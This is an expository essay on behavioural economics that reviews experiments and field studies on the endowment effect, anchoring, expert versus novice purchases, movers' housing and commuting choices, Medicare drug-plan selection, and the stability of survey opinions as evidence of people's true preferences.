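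One could also argue that owning something really does make people like it more. If a collector has grown attached to her souvenir during a five-minute survey, she wants to keep it, and her choice isn't a mistake. But an observer still couldn't conclude that she would have picked that souvenir if offered both.

### The trades people avoid

List used different souvenirs each time, so people in his experiments can't have been learning to like a particular one. In another study, collectors who made at least eleven trades a month were also less reluctant to swap a mug for a chocolate bar, or the reverse. Years of dealing in baseball cards seem unlikely to have taught them whether they like chocolate.

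Engelmann and Hollard (2009), in *A Shock Therapy Against the "Endowment Effect"*, think the traders had learned something about trading. They distinguish choice uncertainty (not knowing which of two goods is better for you) from trade uncertainty (worrying about the exchange itself, for example that the other person is cheating or that it is rude to give back a present). This resembles the distinction between value learning and institutional learning, except that someone can understand the rules of a trade perfectly and still think it risky.

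If trade uncertainty is the problem, ordinary trading may do little to reduce it. Suppose swapping is safe, but a woman's worry about it puts her off as much as losing €1 would. She will swap only when she expects to gain more than €1, and then she is thinking about the thing she badly wants and may not notice that nothing went wrong. She never makes the swaps that would gain her 50 cents, which are the ones that would show her that the worry is costing her money.

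To test this, Engelmann and Hollard had 74 people in Martinique, mostly economics students, trade with each other in three rounds. In each round, each person received one of two goods at random: coffee or rice, then crisps or cola, then a notepad or a pen. In some sessions, trading was optional. In the others, anyone who ended a round with the kind of good they started with had to hand it back and got nothing. Afterwards, in return for filling in a survey, each person received either a rewritable DVD or a packet of paper and, alone with the experimenter, could swap it for the other.

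| Given at the end | Swapped after free trading | Swapped after forced trading |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 5 of 20 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| DVD | 7 of 18 (39%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| Average of the two rates | 32% | 46% |

After free trading, what people took home depended on what they had been given, but there was no sign of this after forced trading. Both groups had handled the same goods for the same length of time, so their knowledge of coffee or pens can't easily explain the difference. Even within the free sessions, more trading did not seem to make people more willing to swap. Of the ten people who had traded two or three times, three swapped at the end, and so did three of the ten who had never traded.

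The experiment had only 74 participants, so its evidence is only suggestive. The statistical test for whether the endowment effect was weaker after forced trading fell just short of the usual threshold. Forced trading may also have taught people that the experimenter approved of swapping. Engelmann and Hollard reply that wanting to please an experimenter is itself a concern about the exchange and has nothing to do with whether someone prefers paper or a DVD. On either account, a novice's refusal to swap is poor evidence of which good they prefer, though the reply doesn't show that the endowment effect would disappear outside the laboratory.

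### Shares won in a lottery

Most of these experiments involve a few dozen people and goods worth a few dollars. A much larger test comes from India, where companies going public often get more applications for shares than they can fill. The rules then require a lottery among small investors. Winners get a minimum number of shares, and losers get their money back. Once the shares begin to trade, anyone can buy or sell them at the market price.

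In *Endowment Effects in the Field*, Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai (2017) followed 1.5 million investors who had applied for shares allocated by lottery. At the end of the month after trading began, 62.4% of winners held the shares, compared with 1% of losers. Six months after the lottery, the figures were 46.6% and 1.6%. Similar proportions of both groups should soon have owned the shares, because only luck separated winners from losers.

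Winners who had been making more than 30 trades a month were still about 30 percentage points more likely than losers to hold the shares, which suggests that winners didn't keep them just because they had forgotten about them or found selling a nuisance. Forgetfulness also can't explain why winners were more likely to buy extra shares than losers were to buy any at all. Anagol and colleagues think these results also count against trade uncertainty as the main cause, since people who trade more than once a day are presumably not afraid of trading.

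The gap was smaller among experienced investors, but it did not disappear. Among those who had received shares in more than 30 earlier offerings, 27% of winners and 7% of losers held the new shares, a gap of 20 points compared with 61 for all investors. Experience was not randomly assigned, so part of the difference may be due to the kind of person who keeps applying. An observer should not assume that even a veteran would buy the shares she holds. List's card dealers seem to be an unusually favourable case.

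### Arbitrary prices at the card show

Experience might also protect people from the influence of irrelevant numbers, such as the social security digits that affected business students' bids for keyboards and wine. Alevy, Landry and List (2008), in *Anchors Away*, ran a similar experiment at sportscard shows in Virginia. They gave each person either an unopened packet of football cards or a large jar of peanuts, and asked for the last three digits of her social security number. If these were 123, they asked whether she would sell the good for $1.23. She then named the lowest price she would accept, and either a randomly drawn price or her first answer determined whether she sold it.

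Across all participants, the digits made little difference. People with high numbers asked for $4.41 on average and people with low numbers for $4.17, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The digits had no detectable effect on dealers for either good. Among ordinary collectors, they had no detectable effect for the cards and a weak, uncertain effect for the peanuts, which the collectors hadn't expected to be selling at a card show.

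The effect was large only among people who had been in the card market for a year or less. Among these newcomers, those with high random numbers asked for $6.00, while those with low ones asked for $4.49. In a model that adjusted for age, income and other differences, each extra dollar in the random number raised newcomers' prices by about 54 cents and had no clear effect on other people's. This fits the idea that novices' prices are less reliable, but the evidence is weak because there were only 14 newcomers, and Alevy and colleagues looked at them separately after finding little effect in the data as a whole.

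Some of the prices were also unreliable because some participants seem to have thought they were haggling. About a fifth of participants contradicted themselves, usually by asking for more than a price they had just accepted. People who did this had less experience of the market on average, so they may have had more to learn about how to name a price than about what peanuts were worth to them.

In a second experiment, Alevy and colleagues had 12 inexperienced buyers bargain with four dealers over baseball cards with moustaches drawn on them, which made the cards worthless to anyone else. The experimenters privately told each buyer what a card was worth to her, and each seller what it cost him. Supply and demand implied a price of $13 to $14. Before the first of five trading periods, the experimenters told some groups that an earlier experiment had opened with a sale at $18, and told others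 that it had opened at $9. The first sales averaged $17.70 in the groups told $18 and $9.50 in the groups told $9. By the third period, prices in the two sets of groups were similar.

The effect of a misleading price can therefore wear off in a market even when all the buyers are new. But these buyers' values were induced, meaning that the experimenters assigned them, so the buyers had no tastes to discover. In the noise auctions, where people had to set their own price, groups that started from different figures continued to set different prices.

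### Pharmacists as a benchmark

An observer can look at what experts already choose instead of waiting for novices to gain experience. This is the informed preferences approach, and headache pills are a good case for it. In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 Bayer aspirins online for $6.29 and 100 of its own, with the same dose of the same active ingredient, for $1.99. Shoppers who paid the extra $4.30 might have had a reason to prefer Bayer, or might have wrongly believed they were getting something more for their money.

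Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015), in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, model a shopper who buys the national brand if she believes it is worth at least the extra price to her. Suppose she believes Bayer is worth $6 more than the store brand, but it is really worth only $1 more. If Bayer costs $4.30 more, she buys it and ends up $3.30 worse off than if she had bought the store brand. An observer who watched her react to different prices would learn only the value she believes Bayer has, because she would keep buying it until the price difference exceeded $6. If a pharmacist stops buying Bayer when the difference exceeds $1, and if the two women would benefit equally from the brand, the observer can infer its true value to the shopper from the pharmacist's choices.

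Bronnenberg and colleagues combined surveys with the purchases that American households scanned at home between 2004 and 2011. They compared people shopping in the same chain, in the same area and at the same time of year, and allowed for income and other characteristics. On average, households bought store brands for 74% of their headache pills, compared with 91% when the main shopper was a pharmacist.

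If pharmacists' choices are the right standard for everyone, an ordinary household should choose national brands for about 9 in 100 purchases. It chooses them for 26, so roughly two-thirds of those 26 would be mistakes. An observer can therefore infer little about a shopper's values when she buys Bayer, but can be more confident when she buys the store brand.

Knowledge does seem to explain why pharmacists are different. Nurses bought more store-brand pills than lawyers did, although lawyers have more schooling and higher incomes. Shoppers who could name the active ingredient in all five leading brands were 19 percentage points more likely to buy the store brand than those who could name none. Among people who knew all five and thought store brands were just as safe, a degree or a medical job made hardly any further difference. Free samples at work are unlikely to explain the results, because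 occupation still mattered among people who were no longer employed.

The method depends on experts and novices having the same tastes, at least for whatever distinguishes the brands. Bronnenberg and colleagues give some evidence for this. For example, people who knew more about the pills had much the same preferences as others between tablets, caplets and other forms. They also argue that doctors probably care more than most people about the quality of their medicine, which would lead them to buy more national brands. If so, the comparison understates how many mistakes other people make. But tastes could also differ in the other direction, since a familiar box may comfort an anxious parent but not someone who handles pills all day.

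The assumption also fails if knowledge changes how well the product works. Painkiller brands are known to have placebo effects. Suppose Bayer relieves the shopper's headaches better because she trusts it, and the extra relief is worth $6 to her. If a pharmacist persuades her that the pills are the same, she will save $4.30 but lose that relief. Her original choice matched her values, and the expert's choice was the wrong standard for her.

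Comparing experts with other shoppers gives more mixed results for food and drink. Chefs bought store brands for 77% of their salt, sugar and baking soda, compared with 60% for the average household. Across all 241 types of food and drink in the study, however, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by only about 2% on average, and for 93 types it increased the chance. Many shoppers who pay extra for branded food may therefore be buying something they really prefer. Another possible explanation is that chefs have no special knowledge of products such as fizzy drinks.

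### When professionals look worse

Haigh and List (2002), in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, expected experience to make people more consistent about risk but found the opposite. People with myopic loss aversion mind losing money more than they enjoy gaining the same amount, and they judge each result on its own instead of waiting for the total.

In their experiment, people could bet up to 100 units in each of nine rounds. A bet had a one-in-three chance of winning 2.5 times the stake, and otherwise lost it. Suppose losing a unit feels λ times as bad as winning one feels good. A single round is attractive only if

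2.5 × 1/3 > λ × 2/3,

so λ must be below 1.25. If she sees only the combined result of three rounds, she comes out behind only when she loses all three, which happens 8 times in 27. The same calculation then gives a limit of about 1.56. Someone whose λ is 1.4 would therefore refuse to bet when she sees every result, and bet when she sees them three at a time, even though the odds are the same.

Haigh and List compared 64 students with 54 people from the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade, most of them traders and brokers. The trading-floor group played for four times as much money per unit as the students.

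| Average bet out of 100 | Results after every round | Results after every three rounds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 51 | 62.5 | 11.5 |
| Floor traders | 45 | 75 | 30 |

Estimates of how much risk a trader likes would vary greatly depending on how often the trader saw her results. Estimates for a student would vary less, so the professionals' choices were a less reliable guide to how much risk they like.

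Haigh and List suggest that people may use different mental processes for risky decisions than for choosing between mugs and chocolate. The traders may also have learned, from watching their positions all day, to cut their bets whenever they see losses, since a run of losses on a trading floor may mean that the market has turned. The odds in the experiment never changed, so this habit was useless there. On either explanation, a professional can be a novice at a task that only loosely resembles her job.

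List had also found, in 2002, that professional card dealers could still be inconsistent in some ways. When they saw only one of two sets, they could value a set of good cards more highly than the same set with some poor cards added.

Markets may create the endowment effect in some places. Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, tested the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. Those who lived in isolated areas didn't show the effect, but those with more exposure to markets and modern society did. The two groups may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that markets caused the effect. But it fits poorly with the view that people start out biased and lose the bias through market experience. People might learn to hold on to their property after a little contact with markets, then learn when to part with it after a lot of trading.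 No study has followed the same people through both stages.

What people learn from experience can also be false. In *Learning from Noise* (2020), Anagol and colleagues returned to the Indian share lotteries and found that winners traded their other shares more than losers did when the shares they had won went up, and less when those shares went down. In the model that fitted best, investors treat luck as evidence of their ability. Investors who had received shares several times before reacted less. An observer who saw a first-time winner start to trade heavily might think she had developed a taste for risk, when she had only come to think she was good at trading.

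### Whether skill travels

An observer could trust an expert's choices in unfamiliar settings if expertise carried over to them. William Chase and Herbert Simon published a test of this with chess players in 1973. They showed players a position from a real game for about five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner. The experiment involved only three players, but it suggests that the master's advantage came from knowing the arrangements that occur in games rather than from a better general memory.

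Shoppers' expertise also carried over little from one kind of product to another. In Bronnenberg and colleagues' data, knowing about headache pills did not make people more likely to buy store-brand salt or sugar, and neither did working in health care. Chefs bought more store-brand headache pills than other people, though other food workers did not, which may mean that some of what chefs know about brands applies more widely. The card traders who swapped mugs more readily are a clearer example of skill carrying over, perhaps because swapping works the same way whatever the goods.

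Footballers have provided the most disputed evidence. A player taking a penalty has to be unpredictable. Suppose she scores 50% of the time if she and the goalkeeper both go left, 60% if both go right, and 90% if they go different ways. If she goes left with probability *p*, her chance of scoring is

0.9 − 0.4*p* if the goalkeeper goes left, and 0.6 + 0.3*p* if he goes right.

These are equal when *p* is 3/7, or about 43%. She then scores 73% of the time whatever he does. If she goes left more or less often than this, he can exploit it. She also has to avoid patterns, such as switching sides after every kick. Game theorists call this minimax play, because it makes the worst result he can force on her as good as possible.

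Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), in *Experientia docet*, had professional players and college students play a laboratory game with the same structure as one the professionals faced in their work. The professionals played very close to minimax. They chose each option about as often as minimax prescribes, and their choices didn't depend on their earlier ones. The students' play was far from minimax. Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that the professionals had transferred their skill from the field to the unfamiliar laboratory.

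Levitt, List and Reiley (2009), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, tested how general this was with students, bridge professionals, world-class poker players and American professional footballers. None of the four groups generally came close to minimax. They think the professionals probably couldn't transfer their skill at being unpredictable to an unfamiliar task. The two studies used different footballers, which might explain some of the disagreement, but it wouldn't explain the results for the poker players, who have to be unpredictable when playing for large sums of money.

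Suppose a professional plays the penalty game with cards and picks "left" 60% of the time instead of 43%. An observer who assumes she is as skilled with cards as she is on the pitch may conclude that she prefers the left-hand card. Before using an expert's choices as a benchmark, he should test her skill at the card game with a few rounds in which he already knows what she is trying to achieve.

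## Studies of people who enter a new city or market

Experts and novices may want different things, so some researchers instead follow the same people from their first choices in a new place to their later ones. People who move between cities are good subjects for this because they have chosen homes and commutes before but now face prices and distances they aren't used to.

### Rents and commutes

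In *Mistake #37*, Simonsohn and Loewenstein (2006) studied 928 movers in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which interviews the same American families over many years. Movers from expensive cities at first rented more expensive homes than similar people who had come to the same city from cheaper cities. When they moved again within the new city, they adjusted their spending in a way that reduced this difference.

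Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2019), in *Memory and Reference Prices*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2013, which roughly tripled the sample, and found an effect of similar size. If two otherwise identical people move to the same city from cities whose typical rents differ by one standard deviation, their new rents differ by 3.4%, or $34 on a rent of $1,000 a month. An observer who ignored where people came from would misjudge most of them only slightly.

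Both analyses compare movers with similar incomes, families, ages and education, because people from expensive cities might be richer or care more about housing. They also adjust for how each person's housing costs compared with the typical level in the city she left, since someone who paid well above that level probably likes a good home. These adjustments could miss hidden savings or an unusual love of space, but either should also raise what she pays at her next move, and Simonsohn and Loewenstein found that the effect faded. They also reject poor information about local rents as an explanation, though later evidence from house purchases has reopened that question.

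The evidence that the effect fades is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. In the data covering a longer period, rents in the old city had no detectable influence when people moved a second time, within the new city. But far fewer people made a second move, and Bordalo and colleagues could not show that the influence was smaller than at the first.

Simonsohn (2006), in *New Yorkers Commute More Everywhere*, found the same pattern in commuting. People who moved to a new city chose longer commutes if the average commute had been longer in the city they left. When they moved again within the new city, they revised their commutes in the opposite direction, so those from cities with long commutes tended to shorten theirs. People who simply didn't mind a long commute would presumably have kept it.

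### How old rents could affect new choices

Bordalo and colleagues explain the rent results with a model of memory and attention. When a mover sees a rent, it reminds her of rents she has paid or seen before, especially similar ones, and from these she forms a norm for what a flat should cost. If typical rents are *p*ₒ in her old city and *p*_d in the new one, her norm is

pₙ = pₒ + w(p_d − pₒ).

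The weight *w* depends on how much of her experience is with rents at the new city's level, a share π, and on how readily one rent reminds her of another:

w = πS(0) / [πS(0) + (1 − π)S(|p_d − pₒ|)].

Here *S* measures similarity, and falls as two rents get further apart. She then values a flat at

q − p − σ(p − pₙ),

where *q* is what living there is worth to her in money, *p* is the rent, and σ is how much the gap between the rent and her norm catches her attention. If the rent is below her norm, it feels like a bargain and she values the flat more.

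Suppose she moves from a city where rents are $2,000 to one where they are $1,000. A fifth of her experience is with rents like the new ones, *S*(0) is 1, and *S* for two rents $1,000 apart is 0.25. This gives a *w* of 0.5 and a norm of $1,500. If σ is 0.1, she will pay up to $1,045 for a flat that is worth $1,000 to her. After some years, when four-fifths of her experience is with local rents, her norm is about $1,059 and she will pay at most $1,005. (In the full model, σ also changes, because a rent stands out more the larger the ratio between it and her norm.)

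The model makes two predictions that Simonsohn and Loewenstein's idea of contrast did not. One is that a mover should adapt faster if she has ever lived somewhere with similar rents, even long ago, because seeing the new rents will remind her of the old ones. Bordalo and colleagues tested this on people who had moved twice between cities. Rents in the city they had just left affected people who had never experienced rents like the new ones, but had no significant effect on the others. However, the difference between the two groups was not significant, and the effect in the first group was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at people who had rented before. If the prediction is right, a new city may be less unfamiliar to a mover than it looks to an observer who knows only where she last lived.

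The other prediction is that old rents matter more to people who move somewhere cheaper. A $300 surprise is easier to notice when rents are around $1,000 than when they are around $3,000. In the longer data, movers to cheaper cities accounted for almost all of the effect. Simonsohn and Loewenstein looked for this asymmetry in their shorter sample but did not find it.

### Paying more for the same house

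People who pay higher rent usually get something for it, such as a spare room or a better street. If a newcomer from San Francisco rents a larger flat than locals with the same income, she may enjoy the space, so her higher spending is only weak evidence of a mistake. Paying more than locals for the same home would be stronger evidence.

*Geographic Price Extrapolation, Learning, and Housing Search* (Saccarola, 2026) tested this with Danish records of house sales from 1996 to 2017, linked to tax data on household income, wealth and debts. The main analysis compares the prices paid in 257,222 purchases by people who had moved from another postal area with what locals paid for similar homes in the same area and quarter. Among people who moved from a more expensive area to a cheaper one, those with a 10% larger price gap between the two areas paid about 0.4% more relative to locals. Moving to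 an area one standard deviation cheaper implied paying about $11,300 extra for the median home. People from cheaper areas paid only slightly more than locals, and the size of the price gap made little difference.

These buyers might have chosen homes with better kitchens or views, which aren't in the records. Saccarola therefore compared what different buyers paid for the same house at different times, and found a slightly larger effect. The effect was also stronger among people who had been renting, so it can't come only from buyers spending the proceeds of an expensive house.

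Saccarola thinks the buyers misjudged local prices. Suppose homes in a town sell for about €300,000. A buyer from an expensive city thinks they sell for €340,000, offers €320,000, and gets the first house she bids for. A buyer from a cheap town thinks they sell for €260,000 and offers that. The seller refuses, and so do the next few. If each round of searching gives this second buyer a 30% chance of finding out the true price level, she has an 83% chance of knowing it after five rounds. Both buyers start out wrong by €40,000 and would learn at the same speed, but the first buys a home before she has had time to learn.

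This reverses the pattern in Delaney and colleagues' model, where people mostly correct guesses that are too high. Here, the buyers who guess too low are the ones who discover their mistake. An observer therefore can't assume that people correct high guesses sooner than low ones without knowing which mistakes bring bad news.

Saccarola found further evidence about beliefs by comparing people without siblings who had inherited similar homes in the same area but lived in different areas themselves. Those who lived in more expensive areas set higher asking prices, were more likely to cut them, and took longer to sell, but did not sell for more. Since they were selling, a taste for expensive housing can't explain why they asked for too much. If they had insisted on a high price because they valued the house, they would have had less reason to lower it. In a separate survey of Americans planning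 to buy a home, people's errors about prices in the areas they were considering also depended on how those prices compared with prices where they lived.

Saccarola attributes the newcomer's overpayment to a characterization failure, which someone could prevent by telling her what local homes sell for. In Bordalo and colleagues' model, she may know local rents and still feel that they are cheap. Both could be right, because a tenant can read asking rents in advertisements while a buyer has to guess what a seller will accept. An experimenter could test whether ignorance of local prices is the cause by giving half of a group of movers a list of recent prices before they started looking. If the list removed the influence of their old city, the observer should mainly worry about what newcomers know; otherwise, he should distrust even well-informed newcomers' first choices.

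### What a later change can show

A mover who later rents a cheaper flat may have changed her mind, run out of money or learned something she could not have known earlier. Her later choice therefore doesn't establish that she never really valued the first flat at what she paid, although that inference is the basis of asymptotic choice, the method of trusting what people settle on.

Suppose a woman rents a two-bedroom flat for $1,400 when she arrives from San Francisco, and moves to a $1,200 flat two years later. She may have realised that $1,400 was a lot to pay in this city. She may have used up the savings she brought. She may have known the first flat was too expensive, but taken it in a hurry because her job started on Monday. Or she may have got used to living in less space, as her new friends do. Only the first explanation means that she was wrong about what the flat was worth to her.

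Simonsohn and Loewenstein's results count against some of these explanations. Needing a home quickly might make every newcomer overspend, but it doesn't explain why overspending would depend on rents in the last city. Dwindling savings could explain why people from expensive cities cut back, but not why people from cheap cities would start to spend more. The longer data weaken this argument against the savings explanation, because the effect there comes almost entirely from people who moved somewhere cheaper. Saccarola's detailed wealth records are more reassuring, but only about what people paid for their homes on arrival. They don't show the same buyers correcting themselves at a later purchase.

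A change of taste is harder to rule out. In *Linking residential mobility with daily mobility*, a study of people who moved house in the Netherlands, Tao (2024) argues that attitudes to travel change over time and that new surroundings partly reshape them. If tastes in housing change similarly, a mover who ends up living like her neighbours may have learned what suits her or adopted their standards. If she adopted their standards, both her first flat and the one she chose two years later could have matched what she valued at the time.

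People who move again also differ from newcomers as a whole. Someone who is happy with an expensive first flat has little reason to leave it, so a study of second moves alone will overstate regret among newcomers. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking all newcomers after two years, including those who stayed put, which flat they would choose now. Also asking whether they wished they had chosen that flat at the start would help to separate mistakes from changes of taste.

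### Years in the market for drug plans

Changes are easier to judge when there is something close to a right answer. Since 2006, older Americans have been able to choose among private prescription drug plans through Medicare Part D. Each plan costs a person its premium plus what she pays for her drugs. Suppose she would pay $300 in premiums and $900 at the pharmacy under one plan, and $600 and $350 under another. If she picks the first because its premium is lower, she overspends by $250.

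In *Sinking, Swimming, or Learning to Swim in Medicare Part D*, Ketcham, Lucarelli and colleagues (2012) found that people's overspending fell by an average of $298 between the first year and the second, and that 81% of them overspent less. Those who had overspent most improved most, as did those who switched plans. Part of this could be luck, since someone who does very badly one year will often do better the next without learning anything. But people were more likely to switch if they had been overspending, as you would expect if they were noticing their mistakes.

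By contrast, Abaluck and Gruber (2016) found in *Evolving Choice Inconsistencies in Choice of Prescription Drug Insurance* that the savings people missed by not choosing the cheapest plan grew over time. When they estimated how well people would have chosen from an unchanging set of plans, they found little learning, either by individuals or from one group of enrollees to the next.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a person's overspending can change while her skill at choosing stays the same. Suppose she picks the cheapest plan, which costs her $950 a year when the next best costs $1,000. Two years later, her plan costs $1,250 and the other costs $1,050. If she keeps her plan, she now overspends by $200, even though she originally chose the cheapest one. Abaluck and Gruber attribute most of the growing losses to such changes in premiums and other costs.

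Researchers still disagree about how well people keep up as plans change. Ketcham, Lucarelli and Powers (2015), in *Paying Attention or Paying Too Much in Medicare Part D*, found that half of the people they followed had left their original plan by 2010, that people tended to switch when their plan became expensive, and that overspending in 2010 was still below its level in the first two years. Many people seem to respond when their own plan gets worse. That is a narrower skill than choosing well from a new list of plans, and an observer would need evidence of the broader skill to predict someone's choice from such a list.

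Cost is also only a rough standard for what people value. Someone may pay $100 more for an insurer she trusts, or for better cover in case she falls ill. But staying in a plan is weak evidence of either, because most people had to pick a plan when they first joined, but in later years could keep their old one by doing nothing. So although a woman in her fifth year knows the market better than she did in her first, her enrolment that year may not reflect a decision.

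### When moving brings choices closer to values

Newcomers often have to think about things that residents do out of habit. If residents' habits no longer match what they care about, newcomers' choices could reveal values more reliably. *Habit Discontinuity, Self-Activation, and the Diminishing Influence of Context Change* (Thomas, Poortinga and Sautkina, 2016) describes an experiment with stale popcorn. In a cinema, people who usually ate popcorn at films ate far more of it than people without that habit, but in a dark room that was not a cinema, they didn't. Presumably nobody prefers stale popcorn, so their behaviour in the familiar setting was worse evidence of their tastes than their behaviour in the unfamiliar one.

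Verplanken, Walker and colleagues (2008), in *Context change and travel mode choice*, applied two ideas to people who had moved house. The first, their habit discontinuity hypothesis, is that a change of surroundings disrupts habits and gives people an opportunity to reconsider what they do. The second is that people are more likely to act on values they consider part of who they are when something brings those values to mind. Together, these ideas imply that someone who cares about the environment is more likely to leave her car at home just after moving.

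In one survey, 433 employees of an English university reported how they commuted, how concerned they were about the environment, and when they had last moved. Environmentally concerned people who had moved within the past year drove to work less often than people who were less concerned, and less often than equally concerned people who had not moved recently. An observer trying to work out who cared about the environment would have learned more from the recent movers' commutes.

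The employees came from one prosperous area, and Verplanken and colleagues acknowledged that their 12-month dividing line was arbitrary. Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on 18,053 workers from a representative UK survey and treated time since moving as continuous. They estimated how likely people with weak and strong environmental attitudes were to drive to work alone, adjusting for age, sex, income, social class and rural residence. The last column, calculated from their estimates, shows the factor by which not driving to work alone raises the odds that someone's attitudes are strong rather than weak.

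| Time at current address | Drive, weak attitudes | Drive, strong attitudes | Evidence from not driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 47% | 1.33 |
| 12 months | 63% | 55% | 1.22 |
| 10 years | 66% | 61% | 1.15 |

How people commute is therefore a better guide to newcomers' attitudes than to long-standing residents', but it is a weak guide for both groups. An observer who thinks there is a 50% chance that a recent mover has strong attitudes should raise that to only 57% after seeing her take the bus.

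Thomas and colleagues compared different people at one point in time, so they could not see how anyone had travelled before moving. People who have just moved tend to be younger, and adjusting for age may not remove every related difference. The newcomers' choices also may not have been closer to their values overall. A woman may care about both the environment and getting home in time to see her children. She might take the bus in her first month but drive by her second year because she has learned that the bus takes 70 minutes and is often late. Her later choice would be better informed, even though it fits her environmental attitudes less well. Thomas and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to avoid driving but found it difficult to keep doing so.

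### Following people through a move

Later researchers followed the same people before and after they moved. Haggar, Whitmarsh and Skippon (2019), in *Habit Discontinuity and Student Travel Mode Choice*, surveyed 250 British students twice, about five and a half months apart, and 153 of them moved house in between. Students who moved were more likely to switch to walking or cycling, but the plans they had reported before moving entirely accounted for this. They found no evidence that moving led students with particular values to change more than others.

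These results count against the idea that moving activates values that hadn't been affecting people's behavior, but they fit the idea that moving helps people do what they already intend to. If it does, people's choices after a move would still be a better guide to what they had wanted than their choices before it. But the study was too small to detect weak effects, and 73% of the students already walked or cycled at the start, so few could switch to doing so.

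A much larger study by Clark, Chatterjee and Melia (2016), *Changes to commute mode*, followed 15,200 English workers for a year. Drivers who had said they were willing to act to protect the environment had 1.32 times the odds of giving up driving to work by the following year. They stated this view before they stopped driving, so they can't merely have adopted green opinions to match a new routine. But this doesn't show that moving made their attitudes matter more. The study also used the same national survey as Thomas and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

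Commuting distance mattered far more than attitudes. Drivers whose commute fell from at least three miles to less than three were about nine times as likely to stop driving. When Clark and colleagues used only cases with complete distance data, moving house had no significant effect of its own. Only 15% of car commuters who moved house switched to another way of travelling. Similarly, many people in Bröder and Schiffer's share-picking experiment stuck to a routine that no longer paid.

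Some people couldn't act on their preferences even when they thought about them. In Jones and Ogilvie's interviews for *Motivations for active commuting* (2012), some people who had moved said they wanted to walk or cycle to work but had bought a home too far away, because they wanted a bigger house or couldn't buy a home any closer. Their driving is evidence that they put the house first, but not that they like to drive. Others changed how they travelled only months after moving, so even if a move weakens habits, an observer may not see the result straight away.

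Walker, Thomas and Verplanken (2015), in *Old habits die hard*, followed staff of the conservation charity WWF when their office moved. Their old travel habits weakened gradually while new ones formed, so for a time they might have acted on either. Haggar's thesis, *Habit Discontinuity and Travel Choices* (2016), includes interviews with 29 commuters, none of whom described a break in their habits. This is weak evidence that no break occurred, since people may not notice what they do automatically.

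The wider evidence is mixed. *"Moments of Change" and Low-Carbon Behaviors* (Whitmarsh, Mitev and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 130 articles about events such as moving house, having a child or living through a financial crisis. Some people adopted greener habits after these events and others didn't, often because of money or local transport, and few of the articles tested a theory of why. *Shifting horizons* (Mitev, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2025) followed 256 young people as they started university. The students walked and cycled more and ate fewer animal products, but they also did less environmental campaigning and less ethical shopping. This was probably because starting university made some of these things easier and others harder, rather than because the students' concern for the environment had changed.

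If habits hide people's values, interrupting a habit should make those values more visible, even in people who haven't moved. Travelwest's *The role of habit in travel behaviour* describes an intervention that interrupted car users' driving habits. Afterwards, how much they drove depended less on the strength of their habit and more on whether they felt a moral obligation to drive less. The people most likely to cut back had both a strong habit and a strong sense of obligation, so they had presumably been furthest from acting on their principles.

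Interruptions can also give people information. *Development of Script-Based Travel Mode Choice After Forced Change* reports on frequent drivers who switched to public transport when a motorway closed for eight days. A year later, they were still using public transport more often. Like Engelmann and Hollard's forced traders, they had tried something they would otherwise have avoided.

Novelty may therefore help when people already understand their options and have stopped thinking about them, as many commuters have. House buyers from another city, by contrast, are thinking hard but have the wrong prices in mind. In a Copenhagen trial that Clark and colleagues describe, 373 car owners received a free one-month travel card for public transport. Only those who had moved house or changed workplace in the previous three months used public transport more as a result. The card let these newcomers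 try public transport for free before driving became a habit again.

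## Surveys and AI training ratings on unfamiliar questions

Surveys often ask people about things they have never thought about and will never deal with, such as foreign aid or a distant marsh. Unlike someone who overpays for a flat, they don't have to live with the result of their answer. Companies that train language models also ask people to rate answers on subjects they may know little about. Researchers can learn something about how much a response means by asking the same person again.

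### Answers without opinions

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse used a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

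People's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third as well as those in the second did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second interview should have predicted the third better. Converse explained this by dividing people into two groups, one with fixed opinions and one that answered at random. Political scientists call the random answers non-attitudes. The two-group model fitted almost perfectly for a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power, and somewhat less well for the others.

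If the second group's answers were like coin tosses, 13 in 20 would mean that 30% of people had an opinion on a typical question and 70% had none. Asking three times would not fully separate the two groups, because a quarter of the people without an opinion would give the same answer every time by chance. They would make up more than a third of everyone who looked consistent.

Familiarity seemed to make people's answers steadier. They gave steadier answers about school desegregation and jobs than about foreign aid, and much steadier answers about issues they had brought up themselves elsewhere in the interview.

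Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, blamed the questions instead. He estimated how vague they were and concluded that their vagueness explained nearly all the inconsistency in people's answers. Converse had anticipated this objection, arguing that a question can't simply be bad if it works well for people who care about the issue and fails for everyone else. But a vague question may be clearer to people who already follow the debate, so vagueness could still explain the difference.

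Freeder, Lenz and Turney, in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, averaged each person's answers to four economic questions, which should cancel out much of the error in any one answer, and compared the averages in 1972 and 1976. The correlation between the two years was 0.88 among people who knew which presidential candidate was further to the left on all four issues, but only 0.36 among those who knew this for none of them. General knowledge of politics made much less difference. Freeder and colleagues conclude that much of the instability is in people's opinions rather than in the measurement, and that only about 20% to 40% of Americans have stable views on many policy issues.

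Even stable answers may not reveal what people value. Freeder and colleagues found that people who knew the parties' positions had more stable views, but mainly if they agreed with their own party. Some of them may have chosen the party because of the issue. Others may have adopted their party's position, in which case their answers were stable for a reason that had little to do with the policies themselves.

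Kustov, Laaker and Reller (2020) examined nine surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly and found that views on immigration, by contrast, were remarkably stable, even through major economic and political shocks.

### Randomness in people who do have opinions

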